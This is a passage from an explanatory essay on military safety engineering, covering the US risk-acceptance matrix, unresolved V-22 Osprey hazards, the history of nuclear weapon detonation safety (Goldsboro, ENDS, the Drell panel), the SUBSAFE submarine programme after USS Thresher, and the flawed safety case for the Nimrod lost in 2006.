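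| 4. Influential: informs an operator, who need not act to avoid a mishap | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5. No safety impact | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Index 5 requires no safety work, and index 4 requires only safety tests. At index 3 the programme must test in depth and analyse the software's requirements and architecture. Index 2 adds an analysis of the detailed design, and index 1 adds an analysis of the code.

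Suppose software closes the fuel valve in the invented aircraft. If nothing could intervene when the software failed, the index would be 1. If the software only displayed a warning and the pilot had to close the valve at once, the index would still be 1, because a missing or late warning could also destroy the aircraft. Involving a person therefore does not by itself reduce the checking required. With several independent backups, the index would be 2, which requires less checking.

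A programme can skip these checks, but the omission counts as a risk. If work required at index 1 is incomplete, the programme must record the software's contribution to risk as high, and the manager must either pay for the work or ask for formal acceptance of a high risk. This gives managers a reason to do the checks, but the index measures effort, and a thorough review can still miss a fault. An optional appendix suggests judging any defect the checks find by the number of independent safeguards left. The risk is high if no safeguard remains to prevent a catastrophic or critical mishap, serious if one remains, medium if two remain and low if three remain.

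### Who signs, and what urgency changes

The programme manager signs for low and medium risks. The program executive officer, who oversees a group of related programmes, signs for serious risks, and the service's head of acquisition signs for high ones. The user's representative has to agree formally only to serious and high risks, so a hazard that could kill a whole crew needs just the programme manager's signature if engineers score it as improbable.

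The standard has no separate procedure for urgent fielding. A programme in a hurry can field a system with an unresolved hazard if someone senior enough first accepts the risk of that configuration, then seek a new acceptance when a fix is ready. The standard sets no deadline for the fix.

A waiver lets a contractor deliver something that falls short of a requirement. Under an optional task, the contractor reviews how each requested waiver would affect safety, and if a waiver raises a known risk, an official has to accept the higher risk. A service can approve different definitions or a different matrix for a programme, provided it derives them from the standard ones. If accidents or experience in service show that a risk is greater than the score an official signed for, the programme must seek acceptance again.

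### The V-22 Osprey

The V-22 Osprey takes off like a helicopter, then tilts its rotors forward to fly like an aeroplane. The US Marine Corps, Air Force and Navy all use it, and a joint program office manages it. Four crashes in 2022 and 2023 killed 20 service members. In December 2025 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, and Naval Air Systems Command (NAVAIR), which is responsible for the aircraft's airworthiness, published reviews that found the office had identified many dangerous faults and left them unresolved for years.

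GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025) counted 79 risk assessments since 2010. The program office had closed 45, meaning it had put remedies in place and accepted the remaining risk. The other 34 were still open or under observation. Six of these concerned general dangers of military flying, such as bird strikes. The remaining 28 had a median age of about nine years, and 17 of them had been unresolved for six to 14 years.

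NAVAIR's review of the V-22, quoted in Defense One's *New GAO, Navy reports warn of serious V-22 Osprey safety risks* (2025), covered 12 Class A mishaps in four years. Part failures contributed to seven of them. The office already had those risks in its database but had not dealt with them in time, "which resulted in catastrophic outcomes in 5 of the 12 mishaps".

One known fault was in the clutch between the engine and the rotor gearbox, which could slip and then suddenly grip again, sending a surge of power through the machinery. The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, cites the review as saying that crews first met the problem in 2010 and that the office scored it as catastrophic in severity and remote in likelihood, which made it a serious risk. In June 2022 the fault caused a crash that killed five Marines. The office had no effective remedy for the worst case until 2023, when it limited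 how long the part could stay in service.

The other fault was in the gears, where tiny impurities in the steel, called inclusions, can start cracks. NAVAIR found 22 cases since 2006, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy and GAO Reports Fault Material Issues, Poor Coordination Between Services* (2025). The Air Current had earlier described three unpublished assessments of defects in the steel, from 2014, 2020 and 2022, by engineers at Bell, the company responsible for the Osprey's drive system. Depending on their assumptions, the engineers rated the chance of a catastrophic failure anywhere from improbable to remote. Remote means at least one per million flight hours. The fleet had flown more than 700,000 hours by 2024, so even at one failure per million hours, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time was about 50 per cent.

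Bell could not find a way to remove the inclusions, and inspectors could not detect them. The assessments therefore relied on pilots landing promptly when a sensor found metal chips in the gearbox oil. This combined a warning with a procedure, the two weakest kinds of remedy, and the flight manual did not tell pilots to land promptly. Crews did not have to react immediately to the first or second alert. After the third, the manual advised landing "as soon as practical", which left the timing to the pilot.

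On 29 November 2023 an Air Force crew flying off Japan received a series of these alerts and continued towards its destination. The pilot later turned towards an airfield, but the gearbox failed 49 minutes after the first alert, and all eight people on board died. Investigators suspected that an inclusion had cracked the gear but could not confirm it. They also blamed the pilot's decision to keep flying. The pilot did not know about the pattern of gear failures, because the program office had not shared the assessments widely. All ten earlier in-flight failures linked to the defect had ended in safe landings, which may have made the assumption about prompt landings look sounder than it was.

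The program office formally accepted the overall inclusion risk in March 2024, about four months after the crash, although department policy already required acceptance before anyone or anything was exposed to a risk. Newsday reports that the office had not formally assessed the risk before then, so Bell's assessments apparently did not count as the office's own. If officials had followed the rules for serious risks, the users would have learned of this one, because they would have had to agree to it.

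Program and service officials told GAO that some of the delay arose because the engineering was difficult, funding priorities shifted, and aircraft were hard to take out of service for repairs. NAVAIR added that the three services tolerate different levels of risk. The Southern Maryland Chronicle (2025) reports target dates of 2033 for gears made of cleaner steel and 2034 for the redesigned clutch assembly. In the meantime, NAVAIR (2025) has reaffirmed that the Osprey is airworthy "under established controls", so these fleets will fly with the known risks for most of a decade.

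### Problems with the matrix

The matrix is so coarse that an expensive improvement may not change a score at all; "remote" alone covers a thousandfold range of probabilities. The Air Current reports that in December 2024 the Osprey office estimated that cleaner steel would cut inclusion failures by 85 per cent, but that the risk would still be rated catastrophic and remote. If the cut applies equally to catastrophic failures, their rate before the change must have been above 6.7 per million flight hours.

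The matrix can also rank hazards in the wrong order. A mishap that would cost $10 million and has a one-in-a-million chance of happening is rated a serious risk, although its expected cost is $10. One that would cost $9 million and has a 1 in 1,100 chance is rated only a medium risk, although its expected cost is about $8,200. It may be reasonable to give extra weight to the gravest accidents, but not 800 times as much for another $1 million of damage. The matrix also puts an accident that kills one person in the same top severity category, catastrophic, as one that kills 300.

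Defenders can argue that the matrix is only meant to sort hazards and send each to the right official. When good data on accident frequency exist, the department prefers them to verbal descriptions, and it lets programmes tailor the categories. The defence is fair if the official who signs sees the estimate behind the score and the assumptions used to make it. In the Osprey's case, the assumption about prompt landings mattered more than the score, and anyone could have checked it against the flight manual.

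I think scoring hazards one at a time is the bigger weakness. Suppose the invented transport aircraft has ten hazards, each of which would destroy 0.9 aircraft per million flight hours. Each counts as improbable and is therefore a medium risk, so the programme manager can sign for all ten. Together they would destroy about 11 of the 200 aircraft. A single hazard with the same total rate would be a serious risk and would need a more senior signature.

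NAVAIR found a similar problem in the Osprey. The aircraft had 12 unresolved risks scored as catastrophic and remote, more than any other aircraft in the Navy's fleet, and another 16 scored as catastrophic and improbable. NAVAIR enforced its airworthiness standards strictly when it first certified an aircraft, but did not regularly check afterward whether the accumulated risk still met them.

Adding up scores can overstate the risk. If each of the 12 remote risks caused at least one catastrophe per million hours, together they should have caused at least eight over 700,000 hours, but the review linked three catastrophic outcomes to them. Some of the scores may have been too pessimistic, or some of the hazards may not have been present throughout. A programme therefore has to compare the total with its accident record, which NAVAIR could have done without changing the matrix.

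Scoring hazards separately also misses combinations of them. Before the crash off Japan, a gear was cracking, the manual left the pilot discretion, and the pilot was commanding both the aircraft and the airborne part of an exercise. The aircraft was recording unusual vibrations, but the crew could not see the data in flight. Analysts can look for such combinations using some of the standard's optional analyses, but they can only include what they are allowed to consider.

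The Osprey office left major sources of risk out of its scoring. *Osprey Aircraft* (Moldafsky, 2026), GAO's testimony to Congress, reported that human error during operations accounted for 138 of the 242 causes recorded for serious accidents, and failed parts for 73. Units had named overworked maintainers and inexperienced crews among their top safety concerns. The office ruled these concerns out of scope because the services control personnel and training, so nobody scored them. NAVAIR's review of logbooks in early 2024 found more than 40 safety-critical components still in use beyond their approved life, so any failure rate that assumes timely replacement is unreliable.

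SLDinfo's *Putting the Osprey in the Dock* (2025) objects that GAO itself separates faults in the aircraft too sharply from problems with staffing, training and supplies, and treats the resulting accidents as inherent to the Osprey. The objection has some merit, since a tired mechanic can turn a tolerable mechanical fault into a fatal one. But GAO recommended that the office assess both kinds of risk together. The department agreed, but as of July 2026 GAO still listed all five of its recommendations as open.

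## Designing against accidental nuclear detonation

As with the Osprey, American officials kept some nuclear weapons in service for years after engineers had warned them of dangerous faults. No American weapon has produced an accidental nuclear explosion. But engineers learned from a series of accidents in the 1950s and 1960s that the safeguards were weaker than they had assumed, and they changed how they designed for safety.

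### The accident record

Reese's *DoD nuclear mishaps* reproduces the official summaries of 32 accidents involving American nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1980. Twenty-seven of them involved aircraft. In at least ten, conventional explosive from a nuclear weapon detonated, but none caused even a partial nuclear explosion.

The design of these weapons explains part of that record. Conventional explosive surrounds a core of plutonium or uranium, and the detonators must fire simultaneously to squeeze the core evenly. If a crash or fire sets off the explosive, it usually does so at a single point, which tears the weapon apart and scatters the core instead of squeezing it evenly. A more dangerous accident would send current to the detonators and fire them together, as in deliberate use.

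The record also looks better than it should because many of the weapons had no core inside. Until the late 1950s, crews carried the core separately and inserted it shortly before use. Going by the summaries, 16 of the 32 accidents involved a weapon without its core, or only loose components, so they could not have caused a nuclear explosion. Designers then began sealing the core inside the weapon at the factory. Sealed cores suited missiles, since nobody can insert a core in flight, and they let bombers stand ready. After that change, the main protection against accidental firing was a set of switches and sensors.

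Those switches and sensors nearly failed in January 1961, when a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two 4-megaton bombs. The National Security Archive (2022), which published Sandia's reports on the crash, says the break-up pulled out the lanyards that normally start a bomb's arming sequence. One bomb's parachute opened, its battery came on, and it went through the rest of the sequence. Its arming switch was set to "safe", which kept it from exploding. Weaver cites a later memo in which Parker Jones, a Sandia engineer, noted that the crash had defeated three of the bomb's four safety mechanisms. Jones had little faith in the fourth, a low-voltage switch. Shorted wires or human error had already closed switches of that kind on other flights.

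Reese lists Goldsboro among the accidents in which safety devices prevented arming, though only that one switch did so. A single event defeated the other three mechanisms, so multiplying the failure rates of all four would have badly underestimated the risk. Donnell (2011) concludes from the accident, in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety*, that an accident can mimic the flight environment. A sensor that responds to a fall cannot distinguish a bomb the crew released from one that fell out of a disintegrating aircraft.

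The two later bomber accidents, at Palomares in 1966 and near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968, showed a different weakness. The bombs produced no nuclear yield, but their conventional explosive detonated and spread plutonium, which the switches could not prevent. At Thule, crews spent four months removing about 6,700 cubic metres of contaminated ice, snow, water and debris. The Air Force stopped keeping armed bombers in the air around the clock the day after the crash. Reese also attributes that decision to the rising cost of the flights and to the arrival of missiles that could do part of the bombers' job.

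### Why the Walske letter changed the method

Two months after Thule, Carl Walske limited the chance of a nuclear detonation to one in a million *per accident*, which meant designers had to assume that a crash had happened. Until then, some agencies had been multiplying the chance that a weapon would detonate in a crash by the chance of a crash, so a weapon that was unsafe in a crash could pass because crashes were rare.

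A similar change followed in April 1968 for explosions that start at a single point. Stevens describes an earlier argument that about a 1 in 1,000 chance of a nuclear yield was acceptable if the explosive went off at the worst point, because only one detonation in 1,000 would start there. The new wording applied the one-point limit wherever the detonation began.

Walske also did not require a weapon to work after an accident, which mattered more than the numerical limits. Designers no longer had to reconcile "always" with "never" in a fire, so they could let the fire destroy the weapon as long as a part needed for detonation failed before the safety devices did.

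Sandia's engineers had found they could not calculate the odds of every failure, so they began testing how heat affected the parts. According to Donnell, earlier designers had assumed, without a technical basis, that soldered joints would separate in an accident and that a short circuit to ground would make the weapon a dud. Between 1969 and 1972, Stevens's staff and Sandia's materials specialists exposed coated wires and plastic-encased circuit boards to severe conditions. Every plastic casing they tested charred within some range of temperature and time, and charred plastic conducts electricity. In a fire, current could therefore flow between circuits that the designer had meant to keep apart.

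The finding affected a weapon that had just entered production, the W72 warhead for the Walleye guided bomb. Sandia urged the government to stop production and recall the five or so units already built, and engineers added fuses to prevent high currents. Stevens writes that his staff switched from asking how a system would behave in a fire to asking whether it would behave "in the way we have predicted beforehand". Engineers can answer the second question by relying on a few simple parts whose physics they understand, even if the rest of the weapon behaves unpredictably.

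### Isolation, incompatibility and inoperability

The design approach that came out of this work is called Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, or ENDS. It has three principles.

*Isolation* means keeping unintended energy, such as lightning or stray current, away from the parts that can set off the weapon. Engineers enclose the detonators and firing circuits in a barrier, usually a metal shell. The arming signal still has to get in, so the barrier has openings, each with a switch called a strong link. A strong link blocks current until it receives the right signal, and engineers design it to keep blocking current if an accident damages it.

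*Incompatibility* means that the right signal must be unlike anything an accident could produce. The 28-volt supply in early bombs did not meet this requirement because the aircraft was full of 28-volt wiring. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, gives the example of 440-volt three-phase power, which designers should avoid because it is a common commercial supply. Designers instead use a complex coded pattern called the unique signal. Weaver explains that the weapon does not hold this pattern until the crew deliberately arms it, and that a wrong pattern locks the strong link permanently in the safe position.

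*Inoperability* means that the weapon must become unable to detonate before its protection fails. Engineers choose a part that is essential for detonation, such as a capacitor, as the "weak link" and make sure that heat destroys it at a lower temperature than the strong links can withstand. Wolfgang compares it to the small tube in a fire sprinkler, which has to break long before the steel around it does.

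A typical weapon has two strong links. One needs the coded signal from a person, and the other responds to the motion of the intended flight. The flight sensor alone is not enough, as the Goldsboro accident showed. Designers allow each link a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, so that the two together meet Walske's limit.

### One fire, step by step

Wolfgang describes a transport accident in which a warhead is exposed to a fallen power line and then a fuel fire. The crash wrecks a simple on/off switch that protects the warhead in everyday handling, and mains current reaches the barrier. Both strong links stay open because mains current is not the signal that closes them. At this stage the weak link is intact and the warhead could still detonate, so its safety depends entirely on the strong links.

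When the fuel then burns, the strong links hold at first, but as they get hotter, engineers can no longer vouch for the 1 in 1,000 figure. The weak link must fail permanently before that point, so that the firing system no longer works if the strong links later give way and let current through. Engineers call this the thermal race, and Wolfgang compares it to seeing whether an ice cream bar or a steel lock melts first.

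Engineers need to know only the order in which the parts fail, not how hot the fire will get or how long it will last. That order depends on properties such as melting points, which they can measure in a laboratory. Uneven heating could reverse the order, for example if a jet of flame struck a strong link and missed the weak link, so designers package the two together to expose them to the same conditions.

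ENDS does not stop the fire from setting off the conventional explosive and scattering plutonium. Designers use two other features to reduce that risk. One is a fire-resistant pit, a core built to contain molten plutonium for several hours in burning aircraft fuel. The other is insensitive high explosive, which is much harder to detonate by accident. *Nuclear Warhead Safety* (Drell, Foster and Townes, 1990) reports that ordinary explosive can detonate in an impact at about 100 miles (160 km) per hour, while the insensitive kind needs at least 1,200 miles per hour. But insensitive explosive has only about two-thirds of the energy for its weight, so a warhead that uses it has to be larger and heavier or have a lower yield.

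### How long the old weapons stayed

The first weapons with ENDS entered service in 1977, nine years after Walske's letter. In 1990 only 52 per cent of the stockpile had ENDS and 25 per cent had insensitive explosive.

Some of the early resistance came from Sandia itself. In February 1974 the laboratory's senior managers heard a proposal to refit the older bombs. Stevens writes that two vice-presidents opposed it, arguing that a refit would suggest that Sandia had been imperfect, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that the money would be better spent on research.

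Another vice-president, Glenn Fowler, wrote to the government that November and recommended retiring or refitting seven types of air-delivered weapon over the next decade and replacing four more. Until then, he wanted these weapons on alert aircraft only for missions "absolutely required for national security reasons". Stevens describes the response as mostly delay disguised as detailed safety studies. Sandia's engineers showed visiting officials circuit boards burned in tests and accidents, and two of the most senior visitors reacted angrily. According to the National Security Archive, they took the display as a challenge to how they managed the stockpile. By 1990, about 5,000 people had seen the briefing.

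The worst case was the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers carried on ground alert. Its W69 warhead lacked ENDS, and in 1974 engineers first raised concerns about a fire during engine-start drills or another aircraft crashing into a loaded bomber beside the runway. In 1988 Robert Peurifoy, by then a Sandia vice-president, invited the council that oversaw nuclear weapons to a briefing and received no reply. Little changed until Senator John Glenn took an interest in 1989 and the *Washington Post* reported the dispute in May 1990. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney took the missile off alert bombers two weeks later, and a joint safety study in July found its nuclear safety inadequate. Cheney made the removal permanent in December.

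Stevens lost many of these arguments, and the officials he criticises would no doubt describe them differently. Waiting for replacements made some sense, since refitting a bomb a few years before its retirement wastes money. But this works only if the replacements arrive on time. The old weapons also did not have to stay on alert aircraft in the meantime. Fowler proposed that compromise in 1974, and the government took 16 years to adopt it for the SRAM-A.

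### The Drell panel

In June 1990 Congress asked three physicists, led by Sidney Drell of Stanford University, to examine the safety of the whole stockpile. They reported in December that most of its weapons would need modification or retirement to meet the 1968 criteria. For some weapons, nobody had the data for a credible safety analysis.

The panel also found that some warheads carried a greater risk of accidental nuclear detonation than designers had believed. Earlier computer models had simulated explosions in two dimensions. Faster computers had since made three-dimensional simulations possible, and these showed that the older models were inadequate and sometimes misleading.

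The most difficult case was a new weapon, the Navy's Trident II missile, which carried its W88 warheads in a ring around the third-stage rocket motor. The motor's propellant could detonate and the warheads used ordinary high explosive, so an accident while loading a missile into a submarine might set off the motor and then the warheads. According to Drell and colleagues, choosing insensitive explosive when the Navy settled on the design in 1983 would have meant a modest reduction in yield, perhaps 10 per cent less range, or one fewer than the missile's eight warheads. A safer propellant in the third stage would have reduced the range by less than 4 per cent. The Navy wanted full range with a full load, and officials judged the safety benefit minor because its missiles were kept far from the public.

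The panel recommended ENDS for every weapon, and insensitive explosive and fire-resistant pits for every bomb and cruise missile loaded onto aircraft. It asked for a policy review for the Trident. Harvey and Michalowski later estimated in *Nuclear weapons safety* (1994) that making the Trident safer would cost several billion dollars and require a few nuclear tests. They expected only a minor effect on operations, especially if arms treaties reduced the number of warheads on each missile anyway.

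### Were the upgrades worth the money?

In *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, a paper for the campaign group Tri-Valley CAREs, Mello (1995) argues that further redesign would be a poor use of public money. He accepts that ENDS solved the electrical problem and objects mainly to new explosives and cores. In his view, these would improve safety several orders of magnitude less per dollar than other federal safety spending, expose factory workers to new risks, and require nuclear tests that could encourage other countries to build weapons. He also suspects that the laboratories wanted the work.

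Mello also argues that keeping weapons off aircraft did more for safety than redesign could, and the accident record largely supports this. Of the 16 accidents that might have involved a complete weapon, 15 happened between January 1958 and the spring of 1968, and only one in the next 12 years. ENDS cannot explain the drop because it did not enter service until 1977. The end of the airborne alert is a much better explanation. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush took the remaining bombers off alert, and the Navy stopped loading Trident missiles into submarines with their warheads attached.

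The costs also support Mello's position on the W88. He cites an official estimate that giving it insensitive explosive would cost more than $3 billion. The Drell panel estimated that cleaning up after one explosion that scatters plutonium would cost more than $500 million. At $500 million per accident, the change would have had to prevent about six accidents to recover its cost in clean-up savings alone. The official list has two accidents that spread plutonium widely, both involving bombers. A dispersal near a city could cost far more, but the Navy's new loading procedure had already removed the most likely cause. Drell himself later wrote, with Peurifoy, that the United States should not alter the nuclear parts of its weapons if it was giving up the tests needed to check them.

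Nuclear weapons have injured people in accidents, contrary to Mello's claim that nobody is known to have been injured this way, apart from possible harm to clean-up crews. In March 1958 a B-47 accidentally dropped a bomb without its core near Florence, South Carolina, and the explosion injured several people on the ground. In 1963 an explosion of weapon components at a storage site in Texas slightly injured three workers. In 1950 a bomber crash in California and the bomb explosion that followed killed 19 people, including rescuers.

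Average past casualties are also a poor measure of the value of ENDS, which guards against an event that has never happened. A 4-megaton explosion in North Carolina would have been far worse than any other accident on the list. Drell and colleagues call ENDS relatively simple and inexpensive, so the case for it was strong even if the chance of such an explosion was small. Taking weapons off aircraft was cheaper and quicker, but commanders can reverse that rule, and ENDS still protects weapons that are put back. The panel warned against keeping the SRAM-A in reserve because crews would load it onto bombers again in a crisis, under great stress.

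### What zero explosions can show

At most 16 of the 32 accidents could have ended in a nuclear explosion, and none did. With 95 per cent confidence, that record shows only that the chance of an explosion was below about one in six per accident. Even if the chance had been 1 in 100, which is 10,000 times Walske's limit, there would have been an 85 per cent chance of no explosion in all 16 accidents.

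The Goldsboro accident is more informative than this count because it revealed how three safeguards could fail together, which no number of uneventful flights would have shown. The official list omits incidents that did not damage the weapon, and these have continued. Weaver describes a 2008 fire in a Minuteman missile silo in Wyoming that burned out unnoticed. A maintenance crew found the damage five days later when it came to check a faulty sensor.

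The list provides almost no test of ENDS, because only one of the accidents, a 1980 fuel explosion in a Titan II missile silo in Arkansas, happened after the first weapons with ENDS entered service. Confidence in the system rests on laboratory tests, computer models and the known properties of its materials. These methods cannot confirm Walske's figure for every possible accident, so Drell and colleagues advised the laboratories to keep looking for the largest remaining dangers and designing them out.

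## Certifying a system as safe: US submarines and the British Nimrod

Nuclear weapon designers can base their safety claims on a few parts whose physics they understand, but a submarine or an aircraft has thousands of parts whose failure could kill its crew. The officials who certify it therefore depend on records and arguments that other people produced. The US Navy's submarine safety programme, SUBSAFE, has such a good reputation that NASA began comparing its own methods with SUBSAFE's in 2002. In 2005, Britain's Ministry of Defence finished a formal argument that its Nimrod patrol aircraft was safe, and a Nimrod exploded over Afghanistan the next year.

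### The loss of USS Thresher

On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS Thresher sank during a deep test dive about 200 miles (320 km) off the north-eastern coast of the United States, killing all 129 people on board. Forty years later Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan, who was responsible for SUBSAFE's technical requirements, gave Congress the Navy's reconstruction of the sinking (Sullivan 2003, *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*).

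The Thresher had about 3,000 silver-brazed pipe joints exposed to full sea pressure. During its last overhaul, the shipyard tried a new ultrasonic test on 145 of them, on condition that the testing did not delay the ship, and found that 14 per cent were substandard. If those joints were typical, the submarine went to sea with more than 400 bad ones. Investigators believe that at least one joint failed and flooded the engine room. The crew could not reach the equipment needed to stop the flooding, salt spray short-circuited electrical components, and the reactor shut down. The crew then tried to surface by blowing water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, but moisture in the air system probably froze and blocked the pipes.

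Sullivan said that the exact cause is unknown. The Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), where he worked, now presents uncontrolled flooding as established fact. But the Navy's inquiries found faults in the specifications, shipbuilding, maintenance and operating procedures, so the Navy had reason to change all four regardless of which part broke first.

### What SUBSAFE requires

The Navy set up SUBSAFE within two months and issued its certification rules that December. According to *A Culture of Safety* (Eccles, 2014), the programme has two aims, which are to keep the hull watertight and to ensure that the systems a crew needs to control flooding and recover from it work. It does not cover fire, weapons or the reactor, which have their own safety programmes, or whether the submarine can do its job. In 2004 the Navy wrote separate certification rules for submarines' new computerised steering,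 according to slides published by BSEE, the American offshore safety regulator. Because SUBSAFE's scope is narrow, the Navy can mark on drawings exactly which parts its rules apply to.

For each of those parts, the Navy requires what it calls objective quality evidence, such as a weld form, a pressure test record or a worker's signature certifying that the work met the requirements. Sullivan told Congress that without this evidence there is no certification, "no matter who did the work or how well it was done". The Navy keeps the records for the submarine's whole life. Anyone who later opens a certified system for repair must sign for the work and restore the system to its certified condition. Crews and shipyards also inspect critical equipment at fixed intervals. Under these rules, a shipyard could not use a delay to the ship as a reason to skip a required joint test.

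Auditors check a sample of the work on each submarine after construction or a major overhaul. They also visit the shipyards, engineering offices and headquarters to see whether the procedures there are sound and people follow them.

This evidence has two weaknesses. First, it shows that people followed the requirements, which is reassuring only if the requirements are right. The Navy changed the original criterion 37 times in 11 years before turning it into a manual in 1974, so it evidently did not think it had got everything right at first. Second, people can forge records. In 2021 a metallurgist at a foundry in Tacoma, Washington, pleaded guilty to fraud after falsifying strength and toughness results for submarine steel castings over three decades. Comparing her reported results with the requirements would not have exposed the fraud. A laboratory employee discovered it in 2017 after finding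 altered test cards and other discrepancies in the records.

In 2024 a shipbuilder told the Navy that it had found faulty welds on vessels it had built or overhauled. The Navy named three affected vessels and was reviewing at least 23, but said the welds were not on components that affected the ships' safety (Ziezulewicz, 2024, *Navy identifies three vessels impacted by faulty shipyard weld work*). The shipbuilder suspected that workers had made the welds badly on purpose (Newsradio 970 KFBX, 2024, *Shipbuilder Believes Faulty Welds On Naval Vessels Were Intentional*). It is somewhat reassuring that the welds were on less critical parts, but this does not show that SUBSAFE's stricter checks would have caught them sooner.

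### Who can stop a submarine from sailing

Three offices have to agree before a submarine goes to sea. The programme manager assembles the evidence. The technical authority, a group of engineers with formal powers over particular subjects, sets the requirements and decides whether to allow exceptions. A safety and quality office runs SUBSAFE and the audits. Navy officials call this "separation of powers" in slides held by the National Academies.

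The programme manager presents the evidence to a certifying official with the other two offices present, and any of the three can halt the process until a problem is resolved. They hold a second review after sea trials, before the submarine may operate without restrictions. A submarine programme manager who wants to depart from a SUBSAFE requirement has to persuade an engineer who is not responsible for the schedule. Under the general rules for risk acceptance, by contrast, the Osprey's programme manager could accept low and medium risks without a technical authority's consent.

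The separation is incomplete, because the executive who certifies a new submarine also runs the submarine programmes and is responsible for delivering submarines. This executive must settle the other offices' objections before certifying, but that safeguard depends on having enough good engineers to object. Sullivan told Congress that the command had hired more than 1,000 engineers since 1998 for a net gain of only 300, and that he worried about its ability to oversee the work.

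### What the loss figures prove

Sullivan counted 16 American submarines lost outside combat between 1915 and 1963, about one every three years. Since then the Navy has lost one, USS Scorpion, which sank in May 1968 with 99 men on board. WHRO (2023), a public broadcaster in Virginia, also gives a total of 16 but places them all before the loss of USS Thresher in 1963. The Naval History and Heritage Command cautions in *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents* that any total depends on whether it includes submarines that sank in a shipyard, were raised and returned to service, or were damaged beyond repair.

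The Navy does not count the loss of the Scorpion against SUBSAFE, so officials can say that no certified submarine has ever been lost. Builders finished the Scorpion before the Thresher sank, and the Navy had not yet made the design changes, according to The Day's *Every day, we work to make sure that it does not happen* (2013). But the loss is not evidence that the programme works either. Sullivan said that the Scorpion probably sank for reasons that SUBSAFE would not have addressed.

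At the old rate of one loss every three years, the Navy would have lost about 20 submarines in the 60 years to 2023. The chance of losing at most one would have been about 1 in 20 million, so the fleet clearly became safer. SUBSAFE's share of the improvement is harder to determine, because the earlier period includes two world wars and some very primitive boats, and the loss rate had already fallen before the Thresher sank. Between 1945 and that sinking, the Navy lost two submarines at sea: Cochino after a battery fire in 1949 and Stickleback after a collision in 1958.

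Of the losses in those 18 years, only the Thresher's was the kind of accident SUBSAFE was meant to prevent. At that rate, the Navy would have expected to lose about three more submarines this way by 2023, with roughly a 4 per cent chance of losing none. Even this comparison makes the programme look better than it should, because the 18 years end with the disaster that prompted it. The figures are consistent with SUBSAFE having a large effect but cannot prove it.

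USS San Francisco provides more direct evidence. It hit an undersea mountain in 2005 and returned badly damaged. Two officers told The Day that SUBSAFE had been critical to its return. They were speaking for their own programme, but the inner hull held and the crew could surface, which is what SUBSAFE is meant to ensure.

The Navy also could not tell from its loss record when standards were slipping. In the mid-1980s, with no certified submarine lost in more than 20 years, auditors found defects in certified systems. A senior review, made more urgent by the Challenger space shuttle disaster in 1986, found complacency and a habit of treating requirements as goals. The Navy had made its safety and quality office independent in 1985. Sullivan said staff now have to attend annual training, where they listen to a two-minute recording of a submarine's hull collapsing.

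### Safety cases and ALARP

British officials instead use a safety case, which the Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* defines as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. A safety case starts with a broad claim, such as "this aircraft is safe to fly on patrol", and breaks it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with a test, a calculation or a service record. The argument has to explain why the evidence supports the claim, so test reports alone are not enough.

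The use of safety cases spread after Parliament passed the Health and Safety at Work Act in 1974. Until then, regulators had mostly written detailed rules for particular industries after accidents, and the rules could not keep up with new technology. The new law set goals and left operators to show how they met those goals. After an explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain required safety cases for offshore installations. The Ministry of Defence made them compulsory for military aircraft in September 2002.

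A British safety case usually has to show that risks are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). A risk meets this test when the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For example, a fire suppression system for a fleet might cost £1 million and cut the chance of losing an aircraft with 14 people on board from 1 in 50 to 1 in 500 over the fleet's remaining life. It would save about 0.25 lives on average. If the government values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is about £500,000, leaving aside the value of the aircraft. An ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the system. Under ALARP the operator would probably have to fit it, because a cost of twice the benefit is unlikely to count as grossly disproportionate.

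ALARP is therefore stricter than the American duty to reduce risk as far as cost, schedule and performance allow. The ministry also requires risks to be tolerable, so an operator cannot keep flying a very dangerous aircraft just because repairing it would be extremely expensive. But officials cannot properly apply either test to a hazard they have misunderstood.

### The Nimrod's safety case

On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Helmand in Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had reached a hot-air pipe, at about 400 degrees, in a bay low in the fuselage that the crew could not get to. The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to investigate, and he published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). He had no statutory powers and worked in the Ministry of Defence's own building with some of its staff. Even so, Pennington wrote in *Normalisation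 of Deviance* that the review's conclusions, and the fact that it named the people at fault, left no doubt about its independence.

Haddon-Cave concluded that the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, through a valve that was working as designed. The hot pipe was also working as designed. Haddon-Cave (2017) called the loss a "pure technical failure" in a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, but probably no part of the aircraft had failed. Engineers had created the danger in three stages, by fitting the pipe in about 1969, extending the hot-air system in about 1979 and adding permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. Analysts who asked only how often each part might break would have missed this danger.

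The safety case should have caught it. The Military Aviation Authority lists several of its claims that were wrong.

| Claim in the safety case | Condition of the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A system would detect and put out a fire in the bay | The bay had no such system |
| The hot-air pipe was in use only while the engines started | Crews used it routinely throughout the flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the pipe cooler | The insulation had gaps, and some sections had none |
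| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | The fleet had 30 coupling leaks a year in 1988, and aircraft on operations had about one a fortnight by 2006 |

Anyone with the maintenance records could have checked the leak rate with simple arithmetic. If the rate applied to a whole aircraft, 30 leaks a year would imply 30 million flying hours, or more than 3,000 Nimrods in the air day and night. Even if it applied to each of 100 couplings on an aircraft, 30 leaks a year would imply 34 Nimrods permanently in the air.

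Nobody had checked the four claims with the people who flew and repaired the aircraft, so the claims shared a weakness even though they looked like separate layers of protection. Haddon-Cave found that few people at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, even knew the safety case existed.

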